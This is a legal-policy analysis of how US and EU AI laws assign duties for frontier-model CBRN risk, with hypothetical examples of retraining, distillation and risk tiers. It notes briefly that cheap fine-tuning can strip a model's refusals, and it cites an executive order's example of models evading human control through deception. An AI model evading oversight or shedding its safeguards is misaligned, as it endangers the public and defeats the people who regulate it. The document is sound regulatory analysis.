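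Export-control law's reliance on a foreign recipient is a worse fit for AI models. The AI statutes are right to ignore nationality, since an attacker may well be a citizen of the country he attacks. Anthropic's shutdown also suggests that a nationality rule can be hard to apply to a service with users worldwide.

The "required" test is more promising because it separates the part of an answer that gets someone past a threshold from the rest. An evaluator could use it to find which of a model's contributions matter most to a specialist. For a novice, the evaluator would have to start from what that person can already do, and ordinary methods might then count as required.

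Section 744.6 is the most similar to the AI laws because it also covers assistance with a weapon. Its drafters could omit an exclusion for public information because the rule applies only to people who know that their service may help a weapons programme. SB 53 does not require such knowledge, so its exclusion is more necessary. A legislature could combine the two approaches by applying the exclusion when developers assess risks before release, but not once a developer knows that a particular user is building a weapon.

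## Models that are modified or combined with other software

An attacker may use a model only after it has been modified or combined with other software. A general-purpose model might control a specialised biology tool that another laboratory built. An outside firm might add agent software, which lets the model run programs and order supplies. If the developer has published the model's weights, someone else can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Several parties then contribute to the same harm, and the law has to specify which of them should have assessed the risk.

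### Contributions that add up to more than the whole

Suppose a group has a 1 per cent chance of carrying out an attack by itself. Company A publishes the weights of a model that refuses to help with weapons. A stranger, B, retrains the model so that it no longer refuses, and posts the result online. Firm C sells agent software that lets a model operate laboratory programs.

| What the group uses | Chance of success |
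|---|---|
| Nothing, or only C's software | 1% |
| A's model as released, with or without C's software | 1% |
| A's model as retrained by B | 3% |
| The retrained model with C's software | 10% |

Removing either A's model or B's retraining lowers the chance from 10 to 1 per cent, so each seems to add 9 percentage points. Removing C's software lowers it to 3 per cent, so the software seems to add 7.

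*9 + 9 + 7 = 25 points, although the group's chance rose by only 9*

The total is too high because each contribution depends on the others, so the sum includes the same points more than once. The order also matters, because C's software adds nothing if the group gets it first and seven points if it gets it last.

A court that had to divide damages would need a way to split the nine points. A safety law can avoid splitting them, because more than one party can contribute "materially" to the same harm, but it still has to specify who has the duties. The American laws impose them on developers of very large models, so B and C have no duties under those laws unless their work makes them developers too.

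### Derivatives and the fine-tuning threshold in SB 1047

SB 1047 had the most detailed rules on modified models. In AGORA's copy, a "covered model derivative" could be an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy changed by means other than fine-tuning, a copy combined with other software, or, in certain cases, a fine-tuned copy. The bill banned the release of a model if the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer's testing procedure also had to address later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. Company A would therefore have had to consider people like B before releasing its model.

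A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model became a developer only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The result then counted as a new covered model, and the company took on a developer's duties for it.

The clause on lighter fine-tuning had a fault. It counted a retrained copy as a derivative if the work used *no more* than 3 × 10^25 operations but cost *more* than $10 million. At a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, which matches the bill's main thresholds, $10 million buys 10^25. The literal results would have been:

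- below 10^25 operations, the copy was not a derivative under this clause;
- between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25, it was a derivative, and the original developer had to consider it;
- above 3 × 10^25, it was a new covered model with a new developer.

Most attempts to remove safeguards would fall in the lowest range, because it usually takes much less training to stop a model from refusing requests than to teach it new science. The clause was easy to misread. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, for example, described these derivatives as copies fine-tuned with "at least" 3 × 10^25 operations, but the bill set that figure as a maximum.

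A court could probably have treated a cheaply retrained copy as a covered model. Such a copy still depends on the original training run, which used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, so it arguably met the main definition. The drafters can also hardly have meant to leave out the cheapest way of making a model dangerous.

### The exclusion for combined software

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 both exclude some harm from a model working with other software, but under different conditions. SB 1047's exclusion applied if the model "did not materially contribute to the other software's ability" to bring about the harm. SB 53's exclusion applies if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm itself.

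Suppose a biology tool can already produce dangerous designs, but only a few specialists know how to run it. A novice then gets a general-purpose model to run it for him. The model increases what the novice can do without changing the tool's abilities, so SB 1047, read literally, would have excluded the resulting harm. The attorney general could have replied that a tool has no practical ability to hurt anyone until somebody can operate it. SB 53 makes this argument unnecessary, because the model plainly contributed to the harm.

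The results could be reversed if a model had written part of the tool's code two years earlier but played no role in the attack. The model would have contributed to the tool's ability, as SB 1047 required, but the model's developer could argue under SB 53 that its contribution to the harm was too remote.

SB 53's exclusion also adds very little to the main test, which already requires the developer's activity to "materially contribute" to the deaths or damage. A developer's release of a model will rarely do that if the model itself contributed nothing material. The text does not compare the model's contribution with that of the other software. Because courts dislike redundant clauses, a developer might still argue that the exclusion must set a stricter test for combined systems, perhaps by requiring the model to contribute more than the other software did. But the clause seems to be carried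 over from SB 1047 and to reassure companies whose models do minor jobs, such as formatting reports, inside larger systems. The FRONTIER Act repeats SB 53's version. The first RAISE Act had no exclusion for combined software.

### Deployment and later training under SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as giving outsiders access to a frontier model "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing a model's weights is therefore deployment, and one of the risks it creates is that an outsider will retrain the model.

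However, SB 53 doesn't expressly require a developer to test for that risk. SB 1047 did, and the New York State Senate's text of the first RAISE Act required testing for whether someone could make the model more dangerous by modifying it or combining it with other software. Under SB 53, the developer's own framework determines what it tests. Company A could test its model with the refusals intact, report a low risk, and then publish the weights, which would let anyone remove the refusals. Its main legal worry would be the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

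SB 53 also counts later training toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 3 × 10^25 has used 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

The rule works less well if one company does the first stage and another does the second. The finished model has still had 1.1 × 10^26 operations of training, but a "frontier developer" is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and neither company has done so alone. Read literally, the law covers the model as a frontier model but treats neither company as a frontier developer. A court might count the earlier training toward the second company's total, because the definition of a developer refers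 back to the counting rule, though "has used" does not naturally describe training that another company did.

### When publishing weights counts as a modification

A company may sell access to a model and later publish its weights. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model but leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides what qualifies. The company could argue that publishing the weights does not modify the model, since their values stay the same.

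The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026) would weaken that argument. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is *deployed* that makes a risk assessment necessary. Its three examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, adding a feature, and "releasing a model weight". Including the last example makes sense because once the weights are public, the company can no longer watch for suspicious users or close their accounts.

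The definition is somewhat circular, because a change counts only if it "necessitates" an assessment, and the bill doesn't specify when an assessment is necessary. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue criteria within 180 days of enactment. Under SB 53, unauthorised modification of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, but the federal bill has no such condition. Neither rule would apply to B's retraining, because publishing weights under an open licence authorises others to modify them.

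### Distillation

A developer can also transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one by training the smaller model on the large model's answers, a method called knowledge distillation. The smaller model may end up nearly as capable after far less computing. It will usually fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations.

The first RAISE Act addressed this by counting a distilled model as a frontier model if it had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger frontier model and had cost more than $5 million to train. But the act's duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had spent more than $100 million training frontier models. A start-up that distilled somebody else's model for $6 million would have made a frontier model but had no duties under the act. The rule mainly affected the big laboratories, which could not avoid the act by releasing small copies of their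 own models. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), written before the chapter amendment, predicted the same result under the $500 million revenue test that lawmakers had agreed on.

SB 53 has no rule on distillation. If a distilled model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, it is not a "frontier model", so its expert-level help with a weapon doesn't meet the definition of catastrophic risk. This is true even if the developer of the larger model foresaw the copying, because the larger model did not give the help.

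### The European Commission's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, but it doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) considers that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Further training by the original provider doesn't create a new model, however much computing power it takes.

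The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more computing power. A fixed threshold, like the one in SB 1047, becomes stricter as models grow because it takes less data to reach it.

| Training of the original model | SB 1047: new developer above | EU: new provider above |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 3 × 10^25 (30%) | 3.3 × 10^25 (33%) |
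| 10^27 operations | 3 × 10^25 (3%) | 3.3 × 10^26 (33%) |

Modifiers often don't know how much computing the original developer used. If they can't estimate it either, and the model is one with systemic risk, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is a tenth of the usual threshold, so a modifier can take on duties it would not have had if the developer had disclosed the figure.

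The EU's rule on when someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes a provider seems not to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the European Commission's guidelines to both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but the Commission's page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025, and the law firm mentions no new rule for modifiers. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The FAQ also says the Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

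Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines name a responsible party when the changes are smaller. The law firm infers that the original provider remains responsible unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. It is also unclear whether small changes are counted together, for instance if a firm retrains a model ten times, each time with 5 per cent of the computing used to train the original.

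The Commission makes heavy modifiers responsible because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect systemic risk. That suggests the provider can foresee the effect of smaller changes, which is doubtful. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, knew of no technique for limiting in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and were sceptical that one would appear soon. They suggest comparing the two models' behaviour directly, or using measures such as computing power as an easier substitute. Computing power would be a very poor substitute in B's case, because B used only a tiny fraction of the computing that went into the original, yet anyone who put the same dangerous questions to both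 versions would see the difference.

### One attack under each set of rules

In this example, Company A trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations and is large enough for every law to apply. B used 10^21 operations, which cost about $1,000. C trained nothing. The group uses the retrained model and C's software in an attack that kills 60 people.

| Rules | Company A | B, who retrained the model | Firm C |
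|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Had to test for retraining and combination, and withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable | Not a developer | No duties |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Much the same, but its 100-person threshold isn't met by this attack | Not a large developer | No duties |
| SB 53 | Must assess and disclose the risk under its own framework, and report the attack | Not a frontier developer | No duties |
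| FRONTIER Act | Much the same as SB 53, with a new disclosure if it published the weights after launch | Not a frontier developer | No duties |
| EU guidelines | Provider of the model | Probably not a provider, being far below 6.7 × 10^25 operations | May be the provider of an AI system, with separate duties |

Every set of rules gives A duties as the model's developer or provider, but none clearly gives B such duties, even though B's retraining added as many percentage points as A's model. B and C could still be liable under the older law of aiding and abetting if they knew enough about the group's plans.

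A's best argument under SB 53 is that B made a different model. B's retraining used only 0.0005 per cent of the computing that A had used, which suggests the model is still almost exactly A's, but it changed the model's behaviour towards attackers enough to make it new in that respect. SB 53 has no test for deciding which of these matters more, but a court would probably still call the retrained model a frontier model, because its training included A's 2 × 10^26 operations. The exclusion for combined software wouldn't help A either, since C's software was useless to the group without the model.

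In the EU, the Commission could try to hold B responsible despite the figures, because the one-third rule is only indicative and removing the safeguards arguably changes the model's systemic risk significantly. But B may be an anonymous account, so a regulator has good reason to concentrate on A.

### Objections from developers of open models

Companies that publish weights can object that these rules hold them responsible for the actions of people they cannot control. SB 1047 partly addressed this by limiting its shutdown requirement to derivatives under the developer's control, but its ban on release had no such limit. A defender of the ban would say that the law has to apply before publication because that is A's last chance to prevent misuse. This is a strong reply if the danger is foreseeable, but the ban could also deprive everyone else of a useful model because of a few malicious users.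 SB 53 avoids that trade-off by requiring disclosure and leaving the release decision to the company.

A second complaint, that no company can test every possible modification, is true. Pacchiardi and colleagues also have doubts about predicting the effects of fine-tuning. But A could test the most obvious modification with little effort by removing the refusals itself and repeating its tests. A rule requiring this would cover B's retraining without requiring A to anticipate every other modification.

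Open developers may also think being singled out is unfair, because users can bypass the safeguards of closed models and some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by listing a new fine-tuning capability alongside the release of weights. Unlike an open developer, a company running such a service can inspect the training data and close the customer's account. The European Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who has modified a model, so the company might count as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes through its service.

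Contracts are a less promising solution. Orrick advises providers to require reports from licensees who modify their models, but warns that such terms could disqualify an open model from its exemption from some of the AI Act's duties, because the exemption requires a licence that allows free modification. The guidelines permit proportionate safety restrictions on use. The conflict hardly matters for the largest models, since those with systemic risk don't get the exemption. A licence would also do little to stop B, who can ignore it.

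The open developers' case is strongest when the modifier supplies the dangerous knowledge. If B had trained the model on unpublished laboratory data, the retrained model's most useful answers would come from B's data. The exclusions for combined software don't clearly cover this, because data isn't software. A would have to argue that its own contribution wasn't material, and it might lose, since B needed a model capable of learning from the data. A legislature could deal with such cases by measuring A's contribution with the refusals removed but without the new data, which would leave B responsible for what the data added.

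## The dual-use foundation model in Executive Order 14110 and after

Section 3(k) of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" by what it could do, or could do after an easy change (Federal Register, 2023). Definitions based on casualties instead start with an attack and work back to the model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law still uses its computing threshold, and in June 2026 Trump signed an order that also classifies models by their capabilities.

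### The parts of section 3(k)

Under the technical part of the definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means predicting missing pieces of the data (such as the next word) instead of learning from examples that people have labelled. It also had to be useful in a wide range of contexts and contain "at least tens of billions of parameters", the numbers that training adjusts. A model with 40 billion parameters clearly met the size requirement and one with 4 billion didn't, but it was arguable whether one with 12 billion did.

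The rest of the definition required the model to show "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples: making CBRN weapons easier for non-experts to obtain or use, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The list began with "such as," so a model could also qualify through some other serious risk. The order did not define "serious," which left the same doubt as "material" does in SB 53 about whether unlikely but enormous disasters count.

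"Dual-use" had a looser meaning here than in export-control law. A model didn't need a military use to qualify, only a dangerous one.

### Lowering the barrier for non-experts

The weapons example covered a model that poses a serious risk by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" a CBRN weapon. The barriers include the need for knowledge, money, equipment and materials. A chatbot mostly lowers the knowledge barrier, and the order didn't specify whether that was enough if the other barriers stayed high.

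The word "or" suggests that help with one stage could be enough. Suppose a non-expert has a 10 per cent chance of designing a weapon, a 2 per cent chance of then making it and a 50 per cent chance of then using it successfully, and a model raises only the first figure, to 80 per cent.

*without the model: 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.1 per cent*

*with the model: 0.80 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.8 per cent*

The model has almost removed the barrier to design, but more than 99 attempts in 100 would still fail, so a developer could fairly object that it poses little danger by itself. If another tool later raised the chance of making the weapon to 40 per cent, the overall chance of success with the same model would rise to 16 per cent. Officials who assessed each stage separately would see this risk before the other tool arrived.

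Unlike SB 53, the order named a reference actor, a person without training. Its weapons example therefore fits the imaginary tutor described earlier well, since the tutor helps untrained people, but it doesn't fit the consultant, which helps only trained people. Officials could still have relied on the general "serious risk" test for the consultant. Leaving trained people out of the example matters in practice. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use its Claude models for research that might have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

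"Lowering" implies a comparison, but section 3(k) didn't specify what a model should be compared with. It also had no exclusion for publicly available information. A developer might have argued that search engines, or an earlier model, had already lowered the barrier as far as it would go. The early drafts of SB 1047 made the comparison explicit.

### Easy modification and safeguards

A model also met the definition if it "could be easily modified" to show the dangerous performance. In the example from the previous section, Company A's model refused to help with weapons until a stranger retrained it for about $1,000. If the retrained model substantially helped non-experts with weapons, the original would have been a dual-use foundation model even before the retraining. Unlike SB 1047 and the European guidelines, the order set no computing threshold for modifications. More models would therefore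 have met the definition as retraining became cheaper, without any change to the order's text.

The word "easily" narrows the definition somewhat, because few people have the data to teach a model unpublished laboratory methods. Without that word, the definition could arguably cover almost any large model, since people could teach it something dangerous.

Section 3(k) of the order also specified that models meet the definition even if their developers supply them with technical safeguards. A company couldn't escape it by adding a filter that blocked questions about nerve agents. The definition separated capability from risk more clearly than SB 53 does, since under SB 53 a developer can argue that good safeguards make the risk of an attack immaterial.

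The definition mainly triggered a reporting requirement, and the reports had to describe the company's safety measures, so covering models with safeguards was less unfair to a careful company than it may seem. Officials also had a reason to know about a dangerous model behind a good filter, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filter.

### Reporting at 10^26 operations

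Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "potential" dual-use foundation models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The reports had to cover training plans, ownership and protection of the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour.

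Nobody had to measure the barrier to a weapon before deciding who must report. Until the Secretary set other technical conditions, the duty applied to any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the trigger was 10^23. A company can estimate these figures before training begins. For a typical language model, the number of operations is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. A model with 20 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens needs:

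*6 × (2 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^23 operations*

This model is arguably large enough for section 3(k), but its training used only about one four-hundredth of the computing power that triggered a report. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when Biden signed the order, probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to outside estimates, so the general trigger was aimed at the next generation of models. The biological trigger was a thousand times lower because specialised biology models are much smaller.

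| Model | Dual-use foundation model under section 3(k)? | Interim report? | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 2.4 × 10^23 operations, which greatly helps novices make weapons | Yes, if 20 billion parameters is enough | No | No, because it is below the computing threshold |
| General model, 2 × 10^26 operations, poor at every dangerous task and hard to change | No | Yes | No |
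| Protein-design model, 10^24 operations, useful only to specialists | Doubtful | Yes, if it learned mainly from biological sequences | No, because it is below the computing threshold |
| General model, 2 × 10^26 operations, which greatly helps novices once someone removes its refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it creates a foreseeable and material risk of a large enough attack |

The weapons example in section 3(k) mentioned only non-experts, but the reporting rules also covered some expert attackers. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on red-team tests, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on lowering the barrier to biological weapons for "non-state actors", a term that includes a terrorist group with its own microbiologists. This clause didn't require companies to run the tests, so a company that had run none would have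 had no results to report.

### Capability compared with casualties

Section 3(k) required no attack, no minimum number of victims and no causal link between a model and a death, so a model could meet the definition as soon as its training finished. This makes the definition suitable for testing before release. An evaluator can compare how novices perform on a harmless stand-in task with and without the model, and doesn't have to translate the results into casualties, which developers must do under SB 53.

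The order's definition could also cover models that pose smaller dangers. A model that helped novices make a chemical weapon able to injure three people would match the wording of the weapons example, although officials might have decided that it posed no "serious risk" to public safety. SB 53's harm threshold would normally exclude such a weapon.

A capability definition is less useful after an attack, because evidence that a model helps novices in general doesn't prove that it helped a particular attacker, who may have been an expert or may never have followed its advice. That was a small defect in an order about reporting, but a statute that made developers pay damages would need a separate test of causation.

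### The Commerce rule, NIST's drafts and the revocation

In September 2024 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, proposed a permanent reporting rule. It would have kept the general 10^26 trigger and required quarterly reports on training runs above that size, including runs planned for the next six months. The department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

NIST worked on the measurement problem that the trigger did not address, and was starting to supply the baseline that section 3(k) lacked. It released draft voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025. The guidance advised developers to identify who might misuse a model and for what purpose, and the second draft gave more weight to marginal risk.

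President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), Trump instead attributes the revocation to an order he signed three days later. Either way, the proposed reporting rule lost the presidential instruction behind it, and NIST's second draft was less than a week old.

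SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 kept the executive order's compute threshold but not the phrase "dual-use foundation model". The order used the threshold as a temporary trigger for reporting, and these laws made it a permanent part of the definition of a frontier model. A model can meet that definition without lowering a barrier for non-experts, and none of the laws kept the order's lower threshold for biological models.

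Federal agencies used the term "dual-use foundation model" mostly while the order was in force. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, used it in the title of a July 2024 report that recommended monitoring models with public weights rather than restricting them at that point. The idea of a lowered barrier also appeared abroad. The G7's voluntary code for AI developers, published the day Biden signed the order, included lower barriers to CBRN weapons among the risks to address, and the EU's AI Act has similar wording.

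### "Covered frontier models" in the 2026 order

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, uses a new term, "covered frontier model", but does not publicly define it. Section 3(a) of the order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs officials to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to "determine the threshold" at which a model should receive the designation. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials.

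The order's wording leaves some doubt about what the director decides. "Such a determination" most naturally refers to setting the threshold. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) interprets it as designating individual models, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concludes that the director does both. The order separately lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies, without naming the NSA. The Federation's interpretation seems the most practical, since the agency that sets a secret threshold is best placed to apply it, but the text doesn't require it.

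For CBRN weapons, what the benchmark measures matters more than who controls it. A model that taught novices to make a chemical weapon but was poor at hacking would have met Biden's definition, but nothing in section 3 of Trump's order would make it a covered frontier model. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes covered models as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's best, a description that leaves out this limit. The unpublished framework might cover other dangers, but the order doesn't require it to.

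The designation also has weaker formal consequences than Biden's reporting trigger. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for compulsory licensing. The Center for American Progress argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. It cites the export controls that the Commerce Department placed on two Anthropic models in June, and OpenAI's decision two weeks later to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These events show that developers could face consequences for refusing. But the events happened before officials had finished the framework, so the pressure came from other government powers, not the definition.

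Officials had finished the framework by early August, a White House official told CBS News without giving details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). That month the NSA took a key role in the testing programme, but its deputy director didn't name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that his company had submitted its Astra model for review. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered.

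In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she points out that even a model's developers may not learn the threshold if they lack security clearance, and that outsiders can't check whether officials apply it consistently. The Federation of American Scientists objects to the same person setting the standard and judging models against it. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards, while cleared agencies keep the final decision.

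*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a computing or capability threshold, so that developers know when to expect a review. Export-control officials have long published similar limits on encryption strength and processor speed. Biden's order also paired a public computing threshold with a capability criterion that was harder to judge. Reviving that arrangement would tell companies which models the government wants to examine, but officials would still have to add weapons tests to a benchmark that the newer order limits to cyber capabilities.

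## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act, like Executive Order 14110, starts with a model's capabilities rather than the number of people an attack kills. The Act defines "systemic risk" broadly enough to cover both disinformation and nerve agents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, lists CBRN attacks and accidents as one of four risks that every company following it must assess.

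### Systemic risk and high-impact capabilities

Article 3(65), which Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* quotes, requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many users or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the "value chain", the companies and customers that build on a model or use it.

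The Act's reference to an impact on the market is an odd way to describe mass deaths, but it reflects the EU's main legal basis for the Act, its authority to regulate the internal market. A chemical attack that killed hundreds of people in Antwerp would surely count as such an impact. An attack in Brazil might not, but a model that could help attackers in Brazil could also help them in Antwerp, so this distinction rarely matters before a model's release.

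Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as models improve. Suppose a model is among the best today and can coach a novice through a difficult stage of an attack. If its rivals are far ahead in two years, it may no longer have high-impact capabilities under this definition, even though it can still coach a novice equally well.

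The computing threshold partly corrects this. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The older model's training figure never falls, so the presumption continues to apply. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a provider (the Act's term for a developer that puts a model on the market) must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

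The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists criteria such as the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. The Commission could therefore designate a smaller general-purpose model that was unusually good at microbiology. California's attorney general has no such power under SB 53.

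The experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter worried instead that the threshold would cover too much. In a statement on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier to contest. The Commission's text of the Act, current to 27 July 2026, still has the original figure.

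The word "specific" in Article 3(65) may imply a baseline of what weaker models can already do. If an older, weaker model already gives attackers the same help, a provider could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. That argument would exclude help available from other AI models, which SB 53's exclusion for public information does not allow. The Code largely prevents companies that sign it from making this argument, because they must assess CBRN risk in every case.

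The Act mentions weapons only in its recitals, which help courts interpret it but don't create duties. *Recital 110* mentions CBRN risks, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered" for developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons. Biden's order has similar wording but includes the words "substantially" and "non-experts". The recital also lists a model's access to tools and the potential to remove guardrails among the factors that influence systemic risk.

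Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

### Lower barriers and larger attacks

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, supply the detailed definition that the Act lacks. The Safety and Security chapter, published on 10 July 2025, covers risks from "enabling" CBRN attacks or accidents. It names two ways in which a model can do this:

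- "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors";
- "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved".

A model can lower the barriers to an attack or make the attack more deadly, at any stage from the design of a weapon to its use. The uplift formula used so far compares chances of success, so it captures only the lower barriers. Suppose a group has a 2 per cent chance of carrying out an attack that would kill 60 people. If one model triples that chance, and another leaves it unchanged but makes the attack ten times as deadly, the formula counts only the first model's effect.

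*without a model: 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 expected deaths*

*with lower barriers: 0.06 × 60 = 3.6 expected deaths*

*with a larger impact: 0.02 × 600 = 12 expected deaths*

The second model has an uplift of zero under the formula, yet it adds far more expected deaths than the first. SB 53 can also cover this case, because the model's help may materially contribute to the additional deaths, but the Code covers it explicitly.

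The Code refers to "malicious actors", whatever their training, so it can cover both of the imaginary models described earlier. The tutor lowers barriers for people without training. The consultant is a less clear case when it raises a specialist team's chance of success from 70 to 90 per cent, because people that capable have arguably already passed the barriers to *entry*. If the consultant also made their attack deadlier, the clause on increased impact would apply. Otherwise, the AI Office could argue that the Code still covers it by relying on the glossary, which says that "including" and its variants introduce a minimum list to which other cases can be added.

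The Code lists the stages of an attack with "and" where Biden's order used "or". A provider might argue that a model has to help at every stage, from "design" to "use". That reading would exclude almost every model, and it conflicts with the Code's instruction to interpret its measures in light of their purpose.

### From identifying the risk to deciding on release

A company that has signed the Code must identify a new model's systemic risks before releasing it. It must include the CBRN risk, but has some discretion over which others to include. If it thinks the model is harmless, it has to show this in the assessment.

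The company then writes risk scenarios, which describe how the harm might come about. One might involve a science graduate working alone and another a well-funded team. Under the Code, the company decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as the number and detail are "appropriate". Testers must later work as skilfully with the model as the attackers in the scenarios would, so a company that left out the well-funded team could justify weaker tests.

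The company also sets *systemic risk tiers*, or levels of danger, in its own safety framework. Tiers are compulsory for CBRN risk. The company must define them in measurable terms based on the model's capabilities, although it may add other measures. At least one tier must be above the model's present level. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

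In this example, the company starts one tier at the point where graduates using the model complete 30 per cent of a set of harmless stand-in tasks, and the next tier at 50 per cent. (The Code contains no such figures.) The graduates complete 44 per cent. The company can't simply place the model in the lower tier, because it must add a *safety margin* for weak tests, later improvements and safeguards that fail. With a margin of 8 points:

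*44 + 8 = 52 per cent, which is above 50*

The company therefore applies the safeguards it has planned for the higher tier. A capability tier like this one does not measure uplift. The model has added only 4 percentage points if the graduates complete 40 per cent of the tasks without it, but 39 points if they complete 5 per cent. The tier is the same in both cases unless the company includes that comparison in the tier's definition.

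The evaluations must include open-ended testing, and the testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The testers must also check whether safeguards survive retraining. In the earlier example, where a stranger retrained Company A's model, the Code would have required A to test for this. Independent outside evaluators must normally run tests too. A company can go without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

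The company uses all this to estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It may release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

That rule resembles SB 1047's ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk, except that the company decides what is acceptable. It must justify the decision in a report to the AI Office, normally by the day the model reaches the market. The report must include the test results, at least five random samples from each relevant test, and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model, but it must give the office far more evidence than SB 53 requires developers to publish.

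### Comparison with a "similarly safe or safer" model

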